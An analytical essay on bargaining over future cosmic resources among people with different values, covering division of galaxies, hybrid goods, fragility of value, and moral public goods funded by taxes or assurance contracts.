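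Dividing galaxies by distance therefore does not resolve the baseline conflict among people who want the distant ones. When such conflicts are widespread, Forethought is more hopeful about projects that everyone values a little.

### What might the satiable side charge?

The auction also assumes that nobody owns the distant galaxies beforehand. If everyone starts with an equal share, the easygoers might ask a high price even for galaxies they don't need.

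Return to the hundred identical galaxies, with A linear and B satiable to some degree. If all the galaxies stay empty without a deal, the Nash solution gives B fewer galaxies the more quickly extra ones lose their value:

| B's utility from *b* galaxies | Galaxies B gets |
|---|---|
| Fully satisfied by one galaxy | 1 |
| *b*/(1 + *b*) | About 9 |
| Logarithm of 1 + *b* | About 23 |
| *b* (linear) | 50 |

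So B can't use Nash's solution to justify demanding half unless B's values are linear. B could pretend that they are, however. Someone who needs one galaxy has little reason to lie about wanting another 49, but might do it anyway if lying has no downside.

The bargain is different if B already owns 50 galaxies and needs only one. Like the egoist who already has her copies, B then wants nothing A could offer for the other 49.

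Nardo's example avoids this because equal division leaves M with only half of the near resources, so E can offer the other half. Suppose M owned all the near resources from the start, along with half of the distant ones. M's utility would be 100.5 and E's would be 50. M would lose 0.5 by giving up its distant half and E would gain 50, but E would have nothing to offer in return. Guaranteeing that M can keep its home seems the safest way to protect it, but it also removes M's main reason to trade.

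Under a weighted sum with equal weights, an AI would transfer the distant half anyway, because a gain of 50 outweighs a loss of 0.5. This is one of the clearer advantages of a blended objective over division, though M might reasonably object to losing half of what it owned without agreeing. Under division, E could try offering something else in return, such as a promise to help defend the Milky Way. Competition would help too. If thousands of easygoers have distant galaxies to sell, a buyer can turn to someone else when one asks too much, but if they all negotiate as a bloc, they can hold out for more.

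*Stratified Utopia* acknowledges something troubling about one side taking 99% of the stars and calling it fair. Nardo answers that the number of stars is a poor measure of what a share is worth to the people who get it, and that theories equating value with gold, land or labour have done badly. This answer is good if M really has no use for the stars, but less good if M would want them after thinking longer.

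### Why the date matters

People who would sell distant galaxies cheaply now might not do so once they are rich. Forethought represents such a person's utility as *f*(*s*) + *z*, where *s* is what she spends on herself and *z* is what she spends on other goals. Her values are effectively linear once she is rich, because *f*(*s*) levels off while each extra unit of *z* adds the same amount of utility.

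Suppose that, of the hundred galaxies, B values its first at 1,000 and each further one at 1, while A values every galaxy at 1. If they bargain before anyone owns anything, and the galaxies will stay empty if they don't agree, the Nash solution gives B one galaxy and A 99, because giving B a second galaxy would raise its utility by only 0.1% and lower A's by about 1%.

Now suppose they bargain after B has secured its first galaxy. The other 99 are worth 1 each to both parties, so the Nash solution splits them equally. B ends up with 50.5 galaxies and A with 49.5. Waiting raises B's utility by less than 5% but halves the number of galaxies A gets.

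A therefore has a strong reason to bargain early. There is also a more impartial argument for bargaining early. Forethought points out that nobody yet knows what they would want after full reflection, so people may be more willing to accept a fair procedure now than after they learn which side they will be on.

But A's good deal may depend on B not knowing what B would want after reflection. If B would want more galaxies, trading them away now resembles Fred's choice of the box without the diamond. Nardo accepts that the trade would then satisfy people's present values but not their idealized ones. An AI that followed extrapolated volition would have to bargain on behalf of the person B would become, who might insist on nearly half.

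It is hard to say how many people would change in this way. Nardo reports that the part of them that likes weekend parties doesn't care whether the universe is ten times larger or smaller. They admit that this reaction may be unreliable, because people think more abstractly about distant things than about immediate choices. Some mundane values may resist change, since a parent might refuse any reflection that threatened to weaken her wish to protect her children.

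On the other hand, people might tell their AIs to make as much money as possible and end up competing for galaxies they don't want. People might also want more than their neighbours have. Nardo thinks this desire would affect prices more than it would affect competition for galaxies, because people today show off wealth with expensive things rather than heavy ones, and resources near Earth would be scarce and expensive. Over longer periods, groups that plan for the distant future may displace those that don't, a possibility Nardo takes from the economist Robin Hanson.

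The behaviour of very rich people provides a little evidence that great wealth doesn't turn most people into altruists. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year. This doesn't show that their values are satiable, because they probably reinvest most of the returns they don't give away, and someone who keeps accumulating money might do the same with galaxies.

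### When both sides want the same place

Giving two parties separate galaxies doesn't resolve their conflict if both care about the same spot on Earth. In a reply to a commenter, Nardo gives the example of the Temple Mount in Jerusalem. Some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built there, while others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. The site takes up almost no resources, but it matters to these people because of where it is, so neither a copy nor a galaxy elsewhere can replace it.

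Suppose each side values the site at 90 and everything else in the universe at 10. If one side gets the site and the other gets everything else, the second side has only 10. If they toss a coin for the site and share the rest equally, each has an expected value of 50, but believers may be unwilling to gamble with a holy place. They might be more open to exchanging religious concessions, given the earlier finding that people will sometimes give up one sacred value for another but not for money.

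Similar values can make such conflicts worse. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob can probably each gain more by trading with Claudia than with each other, even though the two of them seem to have more in common.

The commenter offered Nardo a different case, in which one person sees the natural world as a place of horrible suffering and another thinks living in an environment managed entirely by AI would be torture. Nardo replies that people who want to end wild-animal suffering usually care about suffering everywhere, so they have far more at stake in the distant galaxies and could concede Earth. Someone who objected only to suffering on Earth couldn't make this trade, and Nardo has no good answer for that case but thinks such values are rare. The commenter wasn't satisfied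 and asked for evidence, arguing that people on both sides clearly exist.

Some disputes about Earth may be easier to settle. Another commenter asks whether people who want to live forever or have a mechanical body would have to leave Earth. Nardo suggests that everyone could stay and also have millions of copies in space. People might then agree to keep their Earth copies as traditional humans, because this would restrict only a tiny fraction of their copies.

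### How likely is such a division?

Nardo gives a probability of about 5% that something like this happens, based on four premises:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Resources go to whichever values care about them most | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence | 50% |
| They still want different resources when the allocation is made | 45% |
| The allocation lasts | 30% |

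Multiplying the four probabilities gives 5.1%. This is valid only if each one assumes that the premises above it are true, and Nardo calls the calculation naive. In the comments, the estimate becomes 5–10%, with a warning that it could easily change.

Nardo expects the first premise to hold under several procedures, including a market, a negotiation, a war, an AI that follows extrapolated volition, and a dictator with both kinds of values. War is the least convincing example. Nardo thinks each side would fight hardest for the resources it values most, but a commenter expects the winner to take everything. The commenter's view seems more plausible if the winner has linear values, because it would want the Milky Way too and would no longer need the other side's consent.

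The second premise, that the sides have comparable influence, may be stricter than necessary. In Nardo's own example, the Nash solution gives each side what it values most even if one side starts with only a few percent of the resources. Comparable influence matters more in a vote, or when someone unsure which values are right follows the ones she finds most likely. If she were 51% confident in exotic values, she would give them all the resources.

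Nardo also worries that alien civilizations might claim so much of the universe that too little is left for mundane values. But under the essay's estimate, humanity would still have between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even 100,000 galaxies is far more than the Milky Way, so the loss would fall mainly on linear values.

The last premise gets the lowest probability. People's descendants may stop caring about an old agreement, or the side with the distant galaxies may come to want Earth as well. An AI that can make binding commitments might enforce the division, and it would help if galaxies were easier to defend than to attack. A boundary in space also seems easier to maintain than one in time. If mundane values had the whole universe for the first million years and exotic values afterwards, the exotic side would eventually turn Earth's inhabitants into hedonium.

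To protect the inner regions further, Nardo would block information from outside. Otherwise, strange offers and arguments from distant galaxies might change what people want, or make ordinary life seem trivial. Blocking it could make the division last longer, but it would also prevent people from learning what they had given up. That is hard to reconcile with the aim of giving people what they would want if they knew more.

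## Bliss and wisdom in one society: one use that serves two values

If two linear value systems rank every galaxy in the same order, giving near galaxies to one side and distant ones to the other doesn't help. But both could gain if a single galaxy served them both. In an example from Forethought, hedonists care only about bliss, while another group believes in a list of objectively good things, the most important of which is wisdom. The two groups could fill half the galaxies with blissful beings and half with wise ones. Or they could agree to create a shared society whose members are both very blissful and very wise.

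Such a society would be a *hybrid good*, a single use of resources that scores well on several value systems at once. (The term has another meaning in the philosophy of wellbeing. Wall and Sobel (2025), in *hybrid goods*, apply it to parts of a person's wellbeing that get their value partly from her attitudes and partly from objective features.)

Forethought gives some reasons to expect hybrids and similar deals. Superintelligent delegates could spend a very long time looking for arrangements that benefit everyone, and making a deal would take few resources compared with the gains. Some improvements may also require little sacrifice. If most people care little about the welfare of digital minds but could raise it while giving up almost nothing, a minority that does care could offer them something in return for doing so. Still, Forethought thinks large gains are unlikely between linear views,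 because the best use of resources on each view may be very specific.

### How good a hybrid has to be

Suppose there are a hundred identical galaxies, A and B have linear values, and a galaxy put to one's own ideal use is worth 1. Equal division then gives A and B 50 each. If a galaxy put to a hybrid use is worth *h* to each of them, building the hybrid everywhere gives each 100*h*, so the hybrid is better only if *h* is more than 1/2.

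With *n* value systems and equal shares, division gives each of them 100/*n*, so the hybrid beats division only if its score, *h*, is more than 1/*n*. The hybrid multiplies what each party gets by *nh*. Since *h* can't be more than 1, the gain can't be more than *n*-fold.

| Value systems | *h* | Each gets from division | Each gets from the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 50 | 90 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 50 | 40 |
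| 10 | 0.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 10 | 5 |

Below the threshold, blending makes every party worse off. If a blended society has 40% of the achievable bliss and 40% of the achievable wisdom, both groups would prefer to divide the galaxies equally, which gives each group 50%. Building the hybrid in only some galaxies doesn't help, because each galaxy they convert changes everyone's total by the same amount, *h* − 1/*n*, which is negative below the threshold.

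Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (February 2026) points out that two parties would only double what they had even if each achieved 99.999% of the possible value in both of their galaxies. A hundredfold gain would require a hybrid that was nearly ideal for 100 value systems at once, and Forethought doesn't expect one to exist in most cases.

Ten parties could split into smaller groups, though, each with its own hybrid. Suppose each value system after the first lowers a hybrid's score by 10% for everyone, so that a hybrid for two scores 0.9 and a hybrid for three scores 0.81. A group of *k* parties that pools its galaxies then multiplies each member's value by *k* × 0.9^(*k*−1). This multiplier is 1.8 for a pair, peaks at about 3.9 for nine or ten parties, and then falls. If each extra value system instead halves the score, a pair gains nothing by pooling and larger groups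 lose value.

A hybrid for everyone can pass the threshold and still be unstable. If the ten-way hybrid scores 0.15, each party gets 15 instead of 10. But if two of them could build a hybrid that scores 0.9 in their own 20 galaxies, they would get 18 each and have a reason to leave.

The parties can also own separate galaxies and build a different hybrid society in each. Forethought imagines that a hedonist and someone who cares about freedom own one galaxy each. The hedonist could make her society freer with little loss of pleasure, and the other owner could add pleasure with little loss of freedom. If each gives up 5% of their own galaxy's value to add 40% for the other, both end up with 0.95 + 0.40 = 1.35 instead of 1. Each galaxy then has an average score of 0.675 across the two value systems, which is above the threshold of 1/2.

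### When the total rises and the minority loses

If the shares are unequal, a party gains only when the hybrid's score on its values is higher than its share. A majority with 90 of the hundred galaxies needs a score above 0.9, while a minority with 10 needs one above 0.1.

Now suppose an AI finds a use that scores 0.98 for the majority and 0.04 for the minority. If it puts all the galaxies to this use, the majority gets 98 and the minority gets 4. The total rises from 100 to 102, so an AI that maximizes the unweighted sum will do it, although the minority loses 60% of what it would have had. Weighting the sum by group size is even worse for the minority. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a galaxy put to the new use scores 0.886 and a galaxy devoted entirely to the majority scores 0.9. The AI then devotes every galaxy to the majority, and the minority gets nothing.

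A simple guarantee prevents both results. The AI may adopt a blend only if every party gets at least as much value from it as from using its own share alone. Here the minority can get 10 on its own, so it can reject an offer of 4.

The AI can still build the hybrid while honoring the guarantee. Suppose the minority keeps *x* galaxies for its own ideal use and the AI builds the hybrid in the rest. The majority gets 0.98(100 − *x*) and the minority gets *x* + 0.04(100 − *x*). Both do at least as well as under division when *x* is between 6.25 and about 8.2. The Nash product is largest at about 7.2, which gives the majority 90.9 and the minority 10.9. Their total is about 101.9, only slightly less than the 102 they would get if the AI built the hybrid everywhere.

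The minority's loss in this example depends on its values being linear. If one galaxy's worth of its preferred use would satisfy it fully, a blend worth 4 would be more than enough. As Forethought explains in *No Easy Eutopia*, when value has a ceiling on some view, using more resources can make up for using them inefficiently. So a hybrid could be perfectly good for a minority with such a view, even if it would be terrible for one with linear values.

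### Why good hybrids may be scarce

Today bliss and wisdom go together fairly well, partly because health and education promote both. A simple model shows how much a hybrid depends on this overlap.

Suppose a fraction *s* of the resources for an ideal blissful mind goes to things an ideal wise mind would also need, such as energy and memory, and the remaining 1 − *s* goes to bliss itself. The wise mind needs the same total, with 1 − *s* going to wisdom. If each ideal mind takes one unit of resources, a mind with full amounts of both takes *s* + 2(1 − *s*), or 2 − *s*, units. The hybrid therefore scores *h* = 1/(2 − *s*) per unit on each value. If *s* is 0.9, *h* is about 0.91, and both groups get nearly twice the value they would from an even split of resources. If *s* is 0.5, *h* is about 0.67. If the minds have no needs in common, *s* is 0 and *h* is 1/2, so neither group gains.

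This overlap may shrink as technology lets each group design minds more precisely around its own goal. If bliss turns out not to need memories or friendships, hedonists can save the resources these would have used, and *s* falls. The shared society is no worse than before, but the alternatives have improved, so *h* falls too. If the two goals interfere, for instance because constant ecstasy makes it hard to think, *h* could even fall below 1/2.

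Forethought argues that, on linear values, some single arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. This might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Forethought thinks two groups are unlikely to have the same favourite because there are so many possible arrangements. But a hybrid only has to score above 1/2 on average, even if it is nobody's favourite. Whether it can depends largely on how fast value falls as we move away from the ideal.

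Forethought expects it to fall fast. The value of different uses of resources may follow a *fat-tailed* distribution, as wealth and city sizes do, with a few cases far larger than almost all the others. In a preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If value followed intensity, giving these people their second-best experience instead of their best would bring *h* down to 1/2 or less. This is weak evidence, because people may remember intensity badly and an intense experience is not necessarily a valuable one.

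Value may also be a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future full of happy, free clones could then fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity. If we draw five factors at random between 0 and 1, they average 0.5, but their product averages about 0.03, and only one future in a thousand scores above about 0.48.

Because the factors multiply, a compromise that does fairly well on all of them can still be worth less than an equal division. If a hybrid scores 0.9 on each of five factors by the standards of both groups, its value to each group is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, which is better than an equal division. If it scores 0.8 on each, its value is about 0.33, and both groups would do better with an equal division. To break even with two value systems, it has to score about 0.87 on every factor. With ten systems, about 0.63 is enough, but it has to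 reach that score by the standards of all ten.

Yudkowsky has made a stronger claim, which he calls the fragility of value. He thinks losing just one dimension of human values could make the future worthless. For instance, future minds that never got bored might replay one highly optimized experience forever.

Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in an essay about how far people can trust each other's values. Two similar value systems may agree about familiar options, but a powerful optimizer searches a much larger set of options, and the two systems' scores may not be correlated across that set. The best option according to one system could then be no better, according to the other, than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith points out that this applies to people as well as AIs.

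He also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observes that moral systems agree about stealing from the poor and giving to charity because people developed them to fit such cases. They diverge at the extremes, where a utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin and a religious believer might have everyone sing praises in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

This is a good argument against expecting one group's ideal future to satisfy the other by accident. It is weaker against hybrids, because an AI designing one would score every option on both value systems. Suppose that for each group, only one arrangement in a million is at least half as good as the best, and that the two sets are independent. One arrangement in a trillion would then be that good for both groups, and an AI could still find many of them if the number of possible arrangements were astronomical. The main obstacle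 would be a physical trade-off between the goals, as when the blissful mind and the wise mind have nothing in common.

Fragility does make mistakes more harmful, though. If an AI has a slightly wrong idea of wisdom and builds its hybrid in every galaxy, the people who care about wisdom could lose nearly everything. If they had galaxies of their own, they might notice the error in the first one and correct it.

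Some also doubt that values are so fragile. Carlsmith quotes an analogy from the researcher Katja Grace. Human faces could be called fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong, but AI systems trained to produce faces almost never leave out the nose. Similarly, an AI may not make the mistake of leaving out boredom, even if doing so would be disastrous. Carlsmith doesn't find the fragility argument conclusive, and thinks many people would create a far better future than paperclips if they had complete control. But a future could be far better than paperclips and still be worth only 5% of the ideal, half of what each of ten parties could get from its own share.

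Many people also seem to have less demanding values. Someone might be happy with any future in which people are free and live as they like, so she might score a blissful, wise society at 0.95. Forethought calls such views "easygoing" and argues that few plausible views remain easygoing when we spell them out. Linear views require almost all resources to go to nearly ideal uses.

On views with a ceiling on value, waste can matter little, but anything bad may matter a great deal. Suppose one happy solar system gets us halfway to the ceiling on good things, and one miserable solar system gets us halfway to an equally large limit on bad things. A civilization spanning billions of galaxies would then lose over half the achievable value if it contained more than one solar system's worth of misery. People with this view might reject a hybrid that included even a little grief for the sake of wisdom.

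The view could avoid this by subtracting bad things from good ones before applying the ceiling. But then a million galaxies of misery, a million galaxies of equal happiness and one extra utopian solar system would count as a mostly great future, which seems strange. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who wants a precise theory. It applies less clearly to ordinary people, who may never adopt one. Forethought sets aside views that can't compare every pair of prospects.

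### Two gods and a forest

Similar values can make hybrids harder to find. Annie and Bob worship different gods, and they can't build a hybrid because no act of worship serves both. Claudia, the environmentalist, has less in common with either of them, but people who worship Annie's god could live on a planet covered in wild forest, which would satisfy both Annie and Claudia.

Suppose each of the three owns 30 galaxies, and a galaxy of forest planets with worshippers is worth 0.8 to Claudia and 0.8 to the person whose god is worshipped there. Annie and Bob gain nothing by pooling their galaxies. If Annie and Claudia pool theirs, each gets 0.8 × 60 = 48 instead of the 30 she would get alone. If all three join and give each god half the planets, Claudia gets 72 while Annie and Bob get 36 each. Everyone gains, but Annie and Bob would each prefer to make a deal with Claudia alone.

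Forethought calls this a "narcissism of small differences", but it doesn't apply to every pair of similar views. If two hedonists disagree slightly about the best experience, and each scores the other's favourite at 0.95, they can build either one everywhere and nearly double what both of them get. Unlike Annie and Bob, who want incompatible things from the same part of life, these hedonists want nearly the same thing. But if the value of a slightly different pleasure falls off as fast as Yudkowsky suggests, the hedonists are in Annie and Bob's position.

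### Adding up values as vectors

Tomasik represents a value system as a *vector*, a list of the weights it gives to different goods. With the goods in the order happiness, knowledge, complexity and paperclips, a hedonist has the vector (1, 0, 0, 0), and someone with broader values might have (0.94, 0.19, 0.28, 0). To score a change in the world, we multiply the change in each good by its weight and add the results. If a change adds 2 units of happiness, 1 of complexity and 4 of paperclips but removes 1 of knowledge, the hedonist scores it at 2 and the other person at 1.97, so they nearly agree. But if a change adds 10 units of knowledge and nothing else, their scores are 0 and 1.9.

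Tomasik discusses Adrian Hutter's suggestion for finding a compromise, which is to scale each vector in proportion to the number of people who hold those values, or to their power, and then add the vectors. If a paperclip maximizer has twice the power of a staple maximizer, the sum is 2 × (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (2, 1). Tomasik interprets this as a way to divide resources, with two-thirds going to paperclips and one-third to staples. If an AI instead used the same numbers as weights in an objective, it would make only paperclips, as we saw with the two nations.

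The recipe fails when a hybrid becomes available. Tomasik imagines a new kind of staple with room for paperclips inside. The staple maximizer wouldn't normally add the paperclips, but it can offer to do so in return for more than a third of the resources.

Suppose there are 90 tonnes of metal. A tonne of ordinary paperclips is worth 1 to the paperclip maximizer, and a tonne of filled staples is worth 1 to the staple maximizer and 0.6 to the paperclip maximizer.

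| Arrangement | Filled staples (tonnes) | Value to paperclip maximizer | Value to staple maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-to-one split, ordinary staples | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Two-to-one split, filled staples | 30 | 78 | 30 |
| Largest Nash product | 52.5 | 69 | 52.5 |
| Largest weighted sum, weights 2 and 1 | 90 | 54 | 90 |

If the two maximizers keep the two-to-one split, the paperclip maximizer gets all the benefit of the new design and the staple maximizer has no reason to use it. The Nash solution, with the ordinary split as the disagreement point, gives the paperclip maximizer less metal than before but more paperclips.

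If the AI maximizes the weighted sum, it makes only filled staples, because a tonne of them scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 = 2.2, compared with 2 for ordinary paperclips. The more powerful party ends up with 54, which is less than it had without a deal. If filled staples were worth 0.4 to that party instead of 0.6, they would score 1.8, so the AI would make only paperclips and the staple maximizer would get nothing. Guaranteeing the two parties at least 60 and 30 respectively would rule out the AI's choice in both cases.

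Tomasik notes that vectors describe only value systems that add up their components, and don't capture aversion to risk. Someone who values wisdom only in happy beings has no fixed weight for wisdom, because an extra unit is worth nothing to her in a miserable society and a great deal in a blissful one.

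## A million galaxy owners: goods that everyone values a little

Two groups gain from a society that is both blissful and wise only if each values it more than half as much as its own ideal use of the same resources. When a million people share a good, it can be the best use of every galaxy even if each person values it only a thousandth as much as what she would choose for herself.

Forethought imagines a million people who each own one distant galaxy. Each can fill hers with simulated copies of herself or with "consensium", Forethought's name for something that everyone values, such as civilizations of happy people. Everyone's values are linear, nobody cares about anyone else's copies, and each person values a galaxy of her own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium.

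Say each owner values a galaxy of copies of herself at 1 and a galaxy of consensium at 0.001. If the owners decide separately, they all make copies and each gets 1. If they all make consensium instead, there are a million galaxies of it, and each owner gets 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000. Deciding separately gives each owner a thousandth as much, even though she uses her own galaxy in the way she likes best, because she ignores the benefit that consensium in her galaxy would give the other owners.

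Consensium is a *moral public good*, something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever provides it. Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that the sight of poverty distressed him and that he would benefit equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid. So people might all be willing to contribute if everyone else did.

The name comes from *Moral public goods*, a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2020). The post describes a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. A dollar does 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble, but a noble cares a million times less about a peasant's welfare than about her own. If she gives away a dollar, the result is worth one cent to her. If a tax takes a dollar from every noble, the peasants get $1,000, which is worth ten dollars to her. So every noble would vote for the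 tax, though none would donate on her own.

Christiano was answering David Friedman, a libertarian who thought donations could help the poor as effectively as taxes could. Forethought notes the irony that David is Milton Friedman's son.

### Why each person would rather keep her money

Forethought's second model adds basic needs. Ten billion people share $100 trillion equally, so each has $10,000. If someone spends *x* dollars on basics and *y* dollars on copies of herself, and everyone together spends *g* dollars on consensium, her utility is

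*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*.

A dollar spent on copies always adds 0.025 to her utility. A dollar spent on basics adds 1/(2√*x*), which is more than 0.025 until she has spent $400. A dollar spent on consensium adds only 5 × 10⁻¹², so she never buys any when she decides alone. She spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on copies, for a utility of 20 + 240 = 260.

Now suppose that all ten billion people agree to spend their money the same way. Each other person then matches every dollar she puts into consensium, so that dollar adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to her utility, twice as much as a dollar spent on copies. She stops buying copies and spends only $100 on basics, because each further dollar of basics would add less than 0.05. She puts the other $9,900 into consensium, which receives $99 trillion in total. Her utility is 10 + 495 = 505, nearly double what it was before.

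But she could do even better by breaking the agreement. If she goes back to $400 of basics and $9,600 of copies while everyone else pays, her utility is 20 + 240 + 495 = 755. Withholding her $9,900 lowers the value of consensium to her by only about 0.00000005.

| | Everyone else keeps their money | Everyone else contributes |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps her money | 260 | 755 |
| She contributes | 10 | 505 |

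She is 250 better off keeping her money, whatever the others do. If everyone reasons like this, they all end up with 260. Economists call this *free-riding*.

The temptation to cheat is proportionally much smaller among the million galaxy owners. An owner who breaks their agreement gets about 1,001 instead of 1,000, so even a slight reluctance to cheat might be enough to make the owners keep it.

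People with less extreme preferences may contribute something without an agreement, but each gives less as the group grows. *Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory* (2025) models roommates who each divide 10 units of effort between themselves and a shared home. Everyone would be best off if each gave 10/3 units. When *n* roommates choose separately, each gives 10/(2*n* + 1), which is 2 units in a household of two and about 0.05 in a household of a hundred.

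### How many people does it take?

Let *m* be the value someone puts on a dollar of the shared good, compared with a dollar spent on her private good. If *N* people each move a dollar from private goods to the shared one, each gives up 1 and gains *Nm*. They all benefit if *Nm* is more than 1 and break even if it is exactly 1, so the condition for a worthwhile agreement is

*N* ≥ 1/*m*.

For the galaxy owners, *m* is 0.001, so at least a thousand of them have to take part. In the second model, *m* is 5 × 10⁻¹² divided by 0.025, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the threshold is five billion people. A world of four billion people with these values would spend nothing on consensium even if it could coordinate perfectly.

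Not everyone has to join. If six billion of the ten billion people take part and choose the spending that is best for their group, each participant gets about 308, which is still better than 260. But the four billion who stay out get about 552 each.

*N* is the number of owners, not galaxies. If 500 people owned 2,000 galaxies each, each would get 2,000 from copies and only 1,000 from a million galaxies of consensium, so they would have no reason to make a deal. A dictator who owned everything would also prefer copies.

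The same condition applies to an AI with a blended objective. Suppose it maximizes a weighted sum of the million people's utilities, with weights that add up to 1. A galaxy of one person's copies adds her weight to the total. A galaxy of consensium gives everyone 0.001, which adds 0.001 to the total. If the weights are equal, each is a millionth, and the AI makes consensium everywhere without a contract or a tax. But if one person's weight is 0.002, the AI fills all million galaxies with copies of her. The blended objective removes the incentive to free-ride, but it produces the shared good only if nobody's weight exceeds 0.001.

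How much people would value such goods is a guess. In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought assumes that *m* lies between a millionth and 1, with each tenfold range equally likely. A thousand power-holders (people who share control over resources) would then have a 50% chance of being enough, ten thousand would have a 67% chance, and a million would always be enough.

The essay gives two reasons to doubt that *m* is much smaller. First, it is unclear whether people can have preferences so weak that they are hard to distinguish from indifference. Second, if everyone values a good that little, some of them could probably make a better deal within a smaller group. In its February 2026 paper, Forethought is more open to small values of *m*. It thinks people might well value private goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and finds a ratio of a few billion somewhat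 plausible.

*The value of moral diversity* estimates that between 10,000 and a million power-holders would be best, after taking into account several other considerations, including the chance that some bidder for distant galaxies has the right values. But a larger group is more likely to include someone who would destroy everything. If between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million would do this, and a single person could do it alone, adding people beyond about 10,000 does more harm than good. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that anyone could destroy everything alone, and suspects that the best number is higher than the number its models give.

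The estimate also assumes that power-holders differ from one another as much as two randomly chosen people do. A group that seized power together would probably be much more alike. Ten thousand colleagues might have fewer private goals to trade away, and the values they share might differ from most people's.

### Taxes

Governments pay for most public goods today by taxing everyone, and Forethought thinks this will still be the best method after superintelligence. Each galaxy owner could keep her galaxy and owe part of what it produces in tax. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) also expect democratic governments to keep supplying public goods after people settle space.

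They are less keen on dividing space equally among everyone, because very fragmented ownership makes deals expensive and lets a few people hold out for more. They think medium-sized holdings usually work best, even if whoever arrives first claims them, since trade can move resources to better uses later. But trade alone would not fund consensium. If first arrivals left space owned by 500 people, there would be too few owners for an agreement at *m* = 0.001.

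The number of governments matters as well as the number of owners. In Christiano's foreign aid example, people in rich countries care equally about themselves, their own country and the world. A country deciding alone might send 10% of its redistribution abroad, though everyone would prefer a joint commitment to send 50%. Millions of independent governments in space would have the same problem, so Forethought favours many power-holders but few governments.

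A tax hurts people who don't value what it pays for. In the second model, someone who gets nothing from consensium has a utility of 260 if she keeps her money and 10 if the government takes $9,900 of it. Christiano would be glad to exempt purely selfish people, but says you can't just ask people whether they want to pay more tax, and he isn't very troubled if the most selfish lose a little. But the nobles in his kingdom would favour a 90% income tax, so a purely selfish noble would lose most of her income.

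If a billion of the ten billion people were indifferent to consensium and the government could identify them, it could exempt them from the tax. They would keep their 260, and the other nine billion would get about 456 each instead of 505. The economist Erik Lindahl proposed something like this in the 1920s, with each person's share of the tax reflecting her benefit from the good. But everyone would then have a reason to say she gets no benefit.

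An AI that had correctly worked out each person's extrapolated volition wouldn't have to ask people what they value. It could tax them accordingly and exempt the indifferent, so that everyone did at least as well as they would with their own share. Few taxes leave no one worse off, and this one depends on knowledge that no government has.

A government that relies on majority votes may do much worse. *Mechanism Design by a Politician* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2024) models a politician who proposes a public good and the contributions to pay for it. The politician needs only enough votes to pass the proposal, but the result binds everyone. In one version, the politician does best by choosing just enough supporters at random and taxing everyone else up to a fixed limit. A minority could pay for the majority's favourite goods without ever getting its own.

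### Contracts

Voluntary contracts are fairer to indifferent people, who can decline to sign and lose nothing. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* argues that advanced AI could improve coordination enough to remove the need for a central authority. Forethought initially hoped for something similar, since superintelligence should make deals easier to make and promises easier to trust, but it now thinks free-riding would remain a problem even with both improvements.

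Under an *assurance contract*, people contribute only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everyone who values the good to sign, nobody can free-ride, because a single refusal cancels the deal. This also makes the contract very fragile. If each of a million people has a one-in-a-million chance of failing to sign, perhaps through carelessness, the contract fails 63% of the time. If that chance is one in 10,000, the contract will almost certainly fail.

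A contract that needs only 90% of people to sign is less fragile but brings back the free-riding. Suppose there are 1,000 people, *m* is 0.01, and each signer pays $1 if at least 900 sign. A successful contract is worth $9 to every person, including those who didn't sign. One person's signature makes a difference only if exactly 899 others sign, in which case she gains $8. If 900 or more others sign anyway, her dollar is wasted. In an equilibrium where everyone signs with the same probability, these must balance:

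8 × Pr(exactly 899 others sign) = Pr(at least 900 others sign).

Forethought calculates that each person then signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time. In another equilibrium, nobody signs.

Larger groups have more to gain, but each signature is less likely to be decisive. With 100 million people, the chance that one signature tips the balance is at most about one in 7,500. If *m* is 0.001, success is worth $90,000 to each person, which is enough to make the contract succeed 99% of the time. If *m* is 0.00001, success is still worth $900 to each person for a payment of $1, but Forethought's formula puts the probability of success at only about 0.1%. (The paper prints 0.001%, which appears to be a slip.)

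Other designs have similar problems. *Dominant assurance contracts* pay signers a small sum if the deal fails. But people free-ride because they hope the deal will succeed without them, and the payment doesn't remove that incentive. *Quadratic funding*, which Christiano likes, tops up donations from a central fund, but somebody has to finance the fund, probably through taxes.

General results also count against voluntary schemes. Valvassori Bolgè summarizes economics research going back to the 1980s, which finds that provision of a public good collapses as the group grows if people's values are private and independent, nobody has to take part, and contributions have to cover the cost. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) reaches a similarly negative result for a profit-maximizing firm that supplies a public good whose cost per person stays the same as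 the economy grows. The galaxy owners are in roughly that position, since each has to give up one galaxy however many owners there are. Forethought cites another proof, by Saijo and Yamato (2010), that some kinds of one-round scheme can't guarantee that everyone contributes. Forethought has looked less closely at schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who contributed earlier.

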